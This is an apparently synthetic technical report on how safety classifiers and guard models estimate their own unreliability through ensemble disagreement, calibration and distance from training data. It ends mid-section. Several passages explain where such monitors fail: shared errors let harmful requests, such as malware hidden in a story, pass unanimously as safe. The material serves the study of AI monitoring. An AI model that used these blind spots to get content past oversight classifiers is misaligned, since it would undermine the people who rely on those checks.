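# Ensemble disagreement, calibration and distance from training data as uncertainty signals for safety classifiers

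## What does a safety classifier output, and what would it mean for it to know when it is unreliable?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies a prompt, response or action as safe or harmful. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) run these classifiers alongside the main model, so that a request for help with a cyberattack can trigger a refusal or a human review even if the main model would have complied. The classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Some of its verdicts are wrong, and a signal measured at the time of the verdict might help identify which ones. The main candidates are disagreement among several trained models, calibrated confidence, and distance from the training data.

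### From text to a number

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are LLMs that developers have trained further (fine-tuned) to classify text as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the input is only the user's message, from response classification, where the input also includes the chatbot's reply. Most guard models generate the word "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" they name a category of harm.

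A number lies behind the word. Before a language model produces its next token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. To get a probability from a guard model, one takes the logits of the two label tokens, ignores all the others, and normalises:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

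With a logit of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.82. Some guard models return a score directly instead of generating either word. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, added an output layer to theirs to do this.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. The simplest uses one layer in the middle of the main model, where each token has a vector of activations. The probe multiplies each vector by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over all the tokens, adds a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Because the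 main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas monitoring every conversation with a second LLM of similar ability could double that cost.

Reward models also return a number, but usually no verdict. The number estimates how good a response is, and developers use it to train a chatbot towards higher-scoring answers or to pick the best of several drafts. Both uses need only a ranking, so developers don't have to choose a cutoff score for bad responses. This report includes reward models because researchers have tried ensemble methods on them as well as on guard models.

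### The threshold and the false positive budget

To turn a score into a verdict, someone picks a threshold. The system treats conversations that score above it as unsafe and those that score below it as safe. A false positive is a safe conversation that scores above the threshold, as when a student asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and gets a refusal. A false negative is a harmful conversation that scores below it, as when a user hides a request for working malware inside a short story and the classifier passes it as safe. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety evaluation of reasoning models, notes that a high false negative rate means unsafe content reaches users.

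Lowering the threshold trades misses for false alarms. It follows that a claim such as "this classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts" means little until one knows how many safe prompts it also flags. The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate first. Feng and colleagues write $S(x)$ for the score of a conversation $x$ and choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that

$$P\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha \quad \text{for safe conversations } x,$$

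with $\alpha$ = 1% in their main experiments. Recall at that false positive rate is then the share of harmful conversations that score above $t_\alpha$. *ExpGuard* (2026), a work on moderation in finance, medicine and law, reports recall at both 1% and 5%.

Suppose, as a running example, that a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and that its classifier has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

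| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 900 harmful conversations and misses 100. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. At a 5% false positive rate, there would be 49,950 false alarms regardless of recall. Developers speak of a false positive budget because harmful conversations are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

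Kramár and colleagues build the budget into their choice of threshold. They minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on "hard negatives" (harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks, such as the one about Equifax) a weight of 2. In the running example, each missed attack then counts about 100 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the weight on misses is ten times smaller. This is because the weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of misses is 10 conversations, while one percentage point of false positives is 9,990.

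### Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

A 1% budget holds for conversations like those the developer used to set the threshold. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a guard model trained on English chat requests, new English chat requests are in-distribution and a log of software tool calls is OOD.

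Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that can call functions, such as one that adds an item to a to-do list. In the training data, the calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". Later, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Nothing in training distinguished honest reports of function calls from dishonest ones, so a guard model may have learned only that function calls are safe. OOD inputs can also be harmless. The same benchmark includes harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili to measure how often a monitor flags inputs as harmful just because they are unfamiliar.

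A safety classifier can be uncertain because an input is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would reduce. For example, a guard model that was not trained on a new slang name for a drug has no good basis for classifying requests that use it, but labelled examples would provide one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself. Owners and thieves both ask how to get into a locked car, and more training examples would not reveal which of them sent a particular request.

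The line between the two depends on the classifier's input. If that includes the rest of the conversation, the question about the car may stop being ambiguous. The distinction still matters for what to do next. Either case can produce a score of 0.5, but the slang calls for more labels, while the locked car calls for a policy decision or more context.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A classifier can "know" that it is unreliable only in a limited sense. A developer can compute a second number alongside the verdict that tends to be high when the verdict is wrong, and set a rule for acting on it. When this number is high, the system usually abstains, meaning it withholds its automatic verdict and passes the case to another model or a person. Some systems use the classifier's own score for this purpose and treat scores near the threshold as uncertain.

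Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting cases and relates the rejection rate to the error rate. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states the rule in terms of penalties: 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount $c$ for abstaining. If the likelier label has probability $p$, accepting it has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should abstain when $1 - p$ is greater than $c$. At $c = 0.1$, it should accept verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9 and abstain on the rest.

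Moderation needs to weight misses and false alarms differently because they do different amounts of damage. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a human review 0.1 and a missed harmful conversation 100. The system should then accept "unsafe" when the probability of harm is at least 0.9, as before. It should accept "safe" only when that probability is at most 0.001, because above that the expected loss from a miss exceeds the loss from a review. In the running example, 0.001 is also the share of all conversations that are harmful, so the system should accept a conversation as safe without review only if it is no riskier than average.

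The rule requires the true probability. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow dealt with the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. A moderator has only the classifier's estimate and has to trust it to the third decimal place.

El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption and described abstention by two quantities that one can estimate from labelled test cases. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts a verdict. Risk is the average loss on the accepted cases, which is their error rate if every error counts as 1. Writing $g(x) = 1$ for "accept" and $g(x) = 0$ for "abstain", and $\ell$ for the loss, they define

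$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

The risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as we accept more verdicts, starting with the least uncertain. Suppose that three of ten verdicts are wrong, and that they come seventh, ninth and tenth in this order. At 60% coverage the risk is zero. At 70% it is one in seven, or 14%, and at full coverage it is 30%, the classifier's error rate without any abstention. A useless signal, which sorts the verdicts at random, gives an expected risk of 30% at every coverage. *CorrectGuard* (2026) applies this kind of curve to security guardrails, sorting their decisions by a separate model's estimate of how likely each one is to be correct. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports the risk of LLM content moderators at fixed levels of coverage.

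El-Yaniv and Wiener also considered how to guarantee that no accepted verdict is wrong. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and accepts a verdict only where all the candidates agree. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule is among the candidates, every accepted verdict is correct because the true rule agrees with it. These are strong conditions, and even when they hold, an infinite set of candidates can force the method to abstain too often to be useful. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which any method with this guarantee must abstain on everything. A practical system has to settle for ranking verdicts by uncertainty so that errors tend to be among the more uncertain ones.

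The ordinary risk-coverage curve has a weakness in moderation, which is that it counts a miss and a false alarm as the same error. In the running example the classifier makes 10,090 errors, a risk of about 1%. Suppose the system now abstains on every conversation that the classifier flags and accepts every "safe". Coverage is still 98.9%, and the risk drops to 100 in 989,110, or about 0.01%. On the curve this looks superb, yet all 100 of the missed conversations have gone through. (A classifier that labelled everything safe would have a risk of 0.1% at full coverage, a tenth of the original, and would catch nothing.)

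### Three signals and the unflagged "safe"

To use ensemble disagreement, a developer trains several classifiers on the same task, runs them all on the same conversation, and treats a wide spread in their scores as a warning that the verdict may be unreliable.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a guard model is correct on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels, a moderator can read its scores as probabilities and set thresholds according to how bad each outcome would be, as Chow's rule requires.

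Distance from the training data measures how different an input is from the examples the classifier learned from. Feng and colleagues phrase this as the question "is this something I've seen before?" A large distance is a reason to doubt the verdict, whether it was "safe" or "unsafe".

All three signals can fail in both directions, but the failures are not equally bad. After a false alarm, the user sees the refusal and may complain, and a reviewer who opens the conversation can reverse the verdict. An abstention leads to a second look by design. A false "safe" with low estimated uncertainty produces no refusal for the user to notice and doesn't trigger a second look.

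In the two-stage system that Kramár and colleagues describe, for example, prompts pass as safe if the probe's score falls below a lower threshold and count as attacks if it exceeds an upper one. An LLM judges those in between. The LLM is more capable than the probe, but it never reads an attack that the probe scores near zero, so improving the LLM would not help catch that attack. The developer is also unlikely to learn of the error, so it may never reach the training data of the next classifier.

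The 100 missed conversations in the running example are among 989,110 "safe" verdicts. If reviewers have time to check 1% of those verdicts, about 9,900 a day, a random sample of that size will contain one miss on average. An uncertainty signal is useful to the extent that the 9,900 verdicts it ranks as most doubtful contain more than one miss.

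## How does disagreement among an ensemble become an uncertainty signal?

A single score of 0.5 can come from an ambiguous request or an unfamiliar one, and several models trained for the same task can help to tell the two apart. If the request is ambiguous, each model should give it a score of about 0.5. If it is unlike anything in the training data, their scores may scatter, because training didn't force the models to treat it alike. This only works if the models differ, since identical copies would always agree.

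### How the members come to differ

The usual starting point is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed for estimating uncertainty in their paper *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A developer starts several copies of one network from different random weights, trains each on the whole dataset in a different random order, and averages their output probabilities. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the random start and order are enough to lead the copies to different ones. The paper recommends five networks by default. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five.

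The developer can also train each member on different data. In bagging, each member gets a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. The sample is as large as the original set but on average contains only 63% of its distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and they point out that deep networks usually do better with more data.

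Developers usually fine-tune guard models from a pretrained LLM rather than training them from random weights. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble this way. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer (a "head"), and fine-tuned each whole copy on a resampled set of human preferences. A variant that takes less compute freezes the shared model and trains only a separate head or low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) for each member. The more the members share, the less compute they need, but the less they can differ. Members from different pretraining runs share the least. Few developers can afford several such runs, but they can fine-tune LLMs that other organisations have published.

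Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Developers normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units set to zero, and take the mean and variance of the outputs.

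Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two methods by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on letters, for which no answer could be right. Monte Carlo dropout gave high-confidence predictions for some letters. The deep ensemble was less prone to this, and its uncertainty on letters grew faster as they added members. Its members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

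*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the best method in practice, and notes that the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of members. The compute needed to run them grows in the same way. Screening every conversation with five guard models would therefore take five times as much compute as screening with one, though five activation probes would still add very little.

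### From five scores to one number

One request from the previous section asks how to get into a locked car, and all five members of an ensemble score it at 0.5. Another uses a new slang name for a drug, and three members score it at 0.05 while two score it at 0.95.

The mean score is 0.5 for the car and 0.41 for the slang. A developer who looked only at the mean would see two borderline cases, with the car slightly more suspicious. Four other rules are common.

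- The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean.
- The highest score of any member is a cautious substitute for the mean.
- The vote split counts how many members fall on each side of a threshold, here 0.5.
- Mutual information compares the uncertainty of the averaged score with the average uncertainty of the members.

Mutual information relies on entropy, which for a score $p$ is

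$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. With $M$ members, scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and mean $\bar p$, the mutual information is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

| | Locked car | Drug slang |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.41 |
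| Variance | 0 | 0.194 |
| Highest score | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Votes for safe and unsafe | 5 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1.00 bit | 0.98 bits |
| Mean entropy of the members | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.69 bits |

The total uncertainty is almost the same for both requests, at 1.00 bits for the car and 0.98 bits for the slang. For the car, all of it is uncertainty within each member's prediction, which is usually interpreted as aleatoric. For the slang, 0.69 bits come from disagreement among the members, which is usually interpreted as epistemic.

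The vote split is the crudest rule. Members that score 0.49 and 0.51 vote differently even though their scores are almost the same, and the locked car example gets a unanimous "safe" only because a score of 0.5 does not exceed the threshold.

The highest score is also a poor measure of disagreement, since five members that all give 0.95 have the same maximum as the five that split over the slang. It is useful for catching harmful conversations that most members miss, but it uses up the false positive budget quickly. If each of five members flags 1% of safe conversations and their false alarms never coincide, applying the same threshold to the maximum flags 5%. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using the maximum scores. This makes the threshold higher, so the ensemble misses some of the extra harmful conversations it would have caught.

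Variance and mutual information usually rank cases in a similar order, but they behave differently near zero, where most "safe" verdicts lie. Suppose four members score a conversation at 0.001 and one scores it at 0.05. These risk estimates differ by a factor of fifty and straddle the 0.001 cutoff that the previous section derived for accepting a "safe" verdict. The variance is about 500 times smaller than in the slang example, but the mutual information is only about 35 times smaller. If a rule adds disagreement to other warning signs, the variance could easily be too small to noticeably change the total.

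### Members as hypotheses

The case for reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. Each setting of a network's weights is a hypothesis about how inputs relate to labels, and the training data $D$ make some hypotheses more probable than others. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, weighted by their probability given the data:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int f(x)\, p(f \mid D)\, df.$$

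No one can compute this integral for a large network. An ensemble replaces it with an unweighted average over a few hypotheses that fit the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a deep ensemble can be interpreted as a Bayesian network after minor changes to how the networks' weights are regularised.

On this reading, mutual information measures how much the true label would reveal about which hypothesis is right. If a reviewer labels the slang request unsafe, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two members that predicted 0.95 from 40% to 93%. A label for the locked-car request would not change the weights, because every member assigned it the same probability.

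The weak point is the number and choice of hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener could guarantee correct verdicts only by checking every candidate rule that fits the data, and a deep ensemble checks five. If training tends to lead to similar solutions, the five can agree on an input while many other rules that fit the data equally well would disagree about it. (Members can also agree because they share an error, which a later section takes up.)

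Gleave and Irving measured how much this matters for fine-tuned language models. They first trained a reward model on the full set of human preferences between summaries and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, using labels sampled from those probabilities, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 means that the two rank the cases identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In a separate test with real human labels, choosing 4,096 training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

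The averaged predictions in these experiments were well calibrated, so the problem was the disagreement between members. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Their main model had only 417 million parameters, and the correlation rose modestly with model size and the number of members, so larger guard models may do somewhat better.

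A more recent experiment on image classifiers fits their suspicion. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained copies of a network on different parts of a dataset and checked whether pairs of them ended in the same "basin", meaning that the loss doesn't rise much along a straight line between their weights. Models from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than models from different basins. Hepburn and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two networks that started from the same pretrained weights, as the members of most guard model ensembles would, ended in the same basin.

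### Estimating the error rate of a whole dataset

The best evidence for disagreement concerns a different task, estimating how often a classifier is wrong across a whole dataset without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the two networks differed only in their random starting weights, they misclassified 33.7% of new images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. The disagreement could have been anywhere from zero, if they made identical mistakes, to 67%, if they never erred on the same image. The error and disagreement rates were closer for pairs trained on separate data, at 34.1% and 35.4%.

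Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. For two classes the argument is short. Take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of training runs would vote "safe". Two runs picked at random disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs really are safe. A random run is wrong on those with probability $1-q$, and wrong on the unsafe ones with probability $q$, so its error rate is

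$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.6$, both rates are 48%. The two rates are also equal at every other value of $q$, and therefore over the whole dataset.

The equality does not hold for each input. Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement is larger than the error on many inputs and smaller on many others, and that the differences roughly cancel. A moderator checking whether one particular "safe" label is wrong can't rely on that cancellation. The total is also too imprecise to track missed harmful conversations, the errors that matter most. With networks that differed only in their starting weights, disagreement was about 9% lower than the error rate. The same shortfall on the 10,090 daily errors in the running example would be about 900 errors, nine times the number of missed harmful conversations.

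The proof also requires the votes to be calibrated on the data at hand, and checking this requires labels. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

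Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to correct for such shifts, at least for some of them. They took hundreds of image classifiers and measured how often each pair agreed, both on familiar data and on shifted data. On six of the eight shifts in their main analysis, the two rates of agreement lay almost exactly on a straight line (after a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution). The accuracies of the individual models lay on nearly the same line. One can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert a known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data:

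$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b.$$

For a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the line fitted to agreement has $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. The predicted accuracy on the new test set for a model with 95% accuracy on the original is 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted to real labels.

Baek and colleagues tested a refined version of this method, and its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points across the eight shifts with a clear line. Using plain agreement as the estimate of accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same shifts. On satellite images, for example, using the line reduced the error from 9.0 points to 1.3. The line was weak or absent for slides of cancer tissue from other hospitals and for wildlife photographs from other cameras, and there the refined method was off by about 5 points.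 A developer can check for the line in advance with a scatter plot of agreement, which requires no labels.

A safety team could use the method when its guard model starts to receive traffic in a new language. The team would need several models, though Baek and colleagues got usable estimates from saved checkpoints of a single training run. The team could then estimate how much accuracy had dropped, which may be enough to decide whether to collect new labels, but it could not identify which verdicts to distrust.

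### Would one larger model do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that ensembles beat their own members and question whether disagreement is the reason. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, much as mutual information does, but with a quadratic measure in place of entropy. For two classes the measure is $U(p) = 2p(1-p)$, and

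$$U(\bar p) = 2\,\text{Var}(p) + \text{average of } U(p_m).$$

For the drug slang example, the ensemble's total uncertainty is 0.484, of which 0.389 is disagreement and 0.095 is the members' average uncertainty. For the locked car example, the total is 0.5, with no disagreement and an average member uncertainty of 0.5. If disagreement were a special signal of unfamiliarity, it would be higher on unfamiliar inputs even when the members' average uncertainty was the same.

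Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. As in earlier work, disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were individually about equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each was individually unsure more often, which a single network's score already reflects. In their calculations, the variance from exact Bayesian inference stays higher on unfamiliar inputs even after controlling for the members' individual uncertainty. They conclude that one should not treat ensemble members as true samples of the hypotheses that fit the data, and they advise caution about using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

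They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

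This is strong evidence against assuming that disagreement detects novelty, though it comes from image classifiers and fairly mild shifts. The results are also averages, so disagreement may still catch some individual errors that a single score would miss. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, because training one large model to match an ensemble is not always easy.

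This result means that an ensemble of five guard models should be compared with a single larger guard model that takes as much compute to run as all five together. Comparing the ensemble with just one of its members is too easy a test. Ranking "safe" verdicts by disagreement is worth the compute only if it finds more missed harmful conversations, in the same number of reviews, than ranking them by the larger model's score.

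## When do ensemble members agree and all err?

Ranking "safe" verdicts by disagreement can find a missed harmful conversation only if the members give it different scores. If all five members score it at 0.02, it goes to the bottom of the review queue, along with hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations. How often this happens depends on how much of their error the members share.

### Splitting the error in two

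Write $t$ for the score that an input ought to get and $s_j$ for the score that member $j$ gives it. The member's error is the difference between them. We can split it into a part $c$ that is the same for every member and a part $u_j$ that is particular to that member:

$$s_j = t + c + u_j.$$

Suppose the individual parts average out to zero, are independent of each other and of $c$, and all have the same variance. Averaging the scores of $J$ members then shrinks the individual parts but leaves $c$ as it was:

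$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Disagreement depends on the gap between each member's score and the mean score $\bar s$. Since $t$ and $c$ are in every score, they cancel:

$$s_j - \bar s = u_j - \bar u, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The shared error therefore counts in full towards the ensemble's error and adds nothing to its disagreement. The preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives both formulas for panels of reward models and LLM judges. It also defines an effective size, the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. For $J$ members, where any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the effective size is $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$.

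For five members, with units chosen so that each member's error has variance 1, $\text{Var}(c) = \rho$ and $\text{Var}(u) = 1-\rho$.

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the members disagree a fifth as much as members with independent errors, but the error of their average has more than four times the variance. Adding members barely helps, since the variance would still be 0.802 with a hundred of them and can never fall below 0.8. Weighting some members more heavily doesn't remove the shared error either, because any weighted average whose weights sum to 1 still contains all of $c$.

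The variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement add up to 1 in every row. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree less has the larger error, and a developer who took low disagreement as a sign of quality would choose it.

A moderator uses disagreement differently, to rank inputs within one ensemble. This works only if the individual errors spread more widely on some inputs than on others. If they had the same normal distribution on every input, the spread of the five scores would be statistically independent of the ensemble's error, and the ranking would be useless. Suppose $\text{Var}(u)$ is 0.1 on familiar inputs and 1 on unfamiliar ones, while $\text{Var}(c)$ is 0.5 on both. From familiar to unfamiliar inputs, disagreement then rises tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8, but the variance of the ensemble's error rises only from 0.52 to 0.70.

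Disagreement would be a better guide if shared errors tended to be large on the same inputs as individual errors. This is plausible, since a strange input could cause both, but checking it requires labelled data. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error in reward models, which suggests that the two kinds of error did not coincide much in theirs. Going from three members to 42 raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.36, which still explains only about 13% of the variation in error. They extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough. The formulas above give a reason to doubt this, because adding members improves the estimate of $\text{Var}(u)$ on each input but provides no information about $c$.

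The test also left out one source of shared error, systematically wrong training labels. The model that supplied the labels also defined the right answers, so the labels were only noisy. The correlation could be lower with human labels that share a bias.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than the variance would pick up $c$. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any quantity $h$ that varies from input to input and averages zero. Now suppose that the right score was $t + h$ all along, and that the shared error was $c - h$. Every member's score is the same as before:

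$$(t + h) + (c - h) + u_j = t + c + u_j = s_j.$$

Five scores of 0.02 could come from five members that correctly recognise a harmless recipe or from five that have all missed the same coded request for a weapon. Anything computed from the scores alone is the same in both cases, whether it is the variance, the mutual information, the vote split or the output of another model that reads only those five scores.

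The proof leaves two options, making further assumptions or bringing in evidence from outside the ensemble. The finding by Jiang and colleagues that disagreement matches the error rate on average relies on the assumption that votes are calibrated. This is a strong assumption because every input on which all training runs would vote "safe" must really be safe, which rules out errors that all runs share.

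Evidence from outside the ensemble usually comes from labels. With a labelled sample, a developer can estimate how often unanimous "safe" verdicts are wrong, but can't identify which unlabelled verdicts are wrong. The sample has to be large because misses are rare. In the running example, only about one in 9,900 "safe" verdicts is a miss, and misses shared by the whole ensemble would be rarer still.

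### How much error do language models share?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

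Shared origins obviously explain some of the agreement. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently a version of the other that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also used regression to estimate what makes two models choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to the rate, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer an estimated 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% if both are average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and having the same base architecture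 added 8.

These results do not transfer directly to safety classifiers, which usually have only two verdicts. Two classifiers that are both wrong about a conversation must give the same wrong verdict, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same conversations. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that covers this case. With two possible verdicts and no probabilities, it reduces to

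$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{chance overlap}}{1 - \text{chance overlap}},$$

where the observed overlap is the share of cases on which the two are both right or both wrong. The chance overlap is what one would expect from independent classifiers with the same accuracies.

Suppose two guard models each miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 misses. Suppose they share 60 instead. Each then misses 40 that the other catches, and both are right about 860. The observed overlap is 92% and the chance overlap is 82%, so $\kappa$ is 0.56. Disagreement can flag the 40 conversations that only the first model missed, but not the 60 that both missed. Five such models with independent errors would all miss the same harmful conversation about once in a hundred days.

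Goel and colleagues applied the probabilistic version of their measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, even though the measure corrects for accurate models agreeing more often by chance. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar errors, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because two accurate models that both correctly answer a mislabeled question are counted as sharing a mistake.

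Guard models return scores as well as verdicts. The closest match to those scores in the study by Kim and colleagues is a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. Kim and colleagues calculated each error by subtracting the human rating from the model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was 0.65. If five guard models had the same correlation, and each had an error variance of 1, their expected disagreement would be 0.28 and the variance of their mean error would be 0.72, about the same as for 1.4 independent models.

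Afrin and Shihab report a similar figure for reward models. A panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

Both figures depend on what counts as the right answer. If a human rating is too low, every model's score appears too high by the same amount, so the rater's mistake looks like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference, with variance $\tau^2$, adds exactly $\tau^2$ to the apparent $\text{Var}(c)$ and doesn't affect disagreement. For noise alone to produce the correlation of 0.65 between résumé ratings, its variance would have to be almost twice that of the models' own errors. Noise probably explains some of the correlation, but it could explain all of it only if the raters were very erratic.

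Afrin and Shihab used another learned model as the reference for their panel of four, which can distort the estimate of shared error in either direction. Independent mistakes by the reference make the shared error look larger, but mistakes it shares with the panel aren't counted as errors. This second problem is common when one LLM grades another. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

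In principle, measuring the members' errors against two references separately and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors can remove the noise, because independent mistakes in the references cancel. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models as references. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, too low for both models to be accurate. If the references were human moderators following the same written policy, a gap in the policy would lead them all to make the same mistake, which wouldn't cancel.

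### Unanimous errors in an ensemble of three

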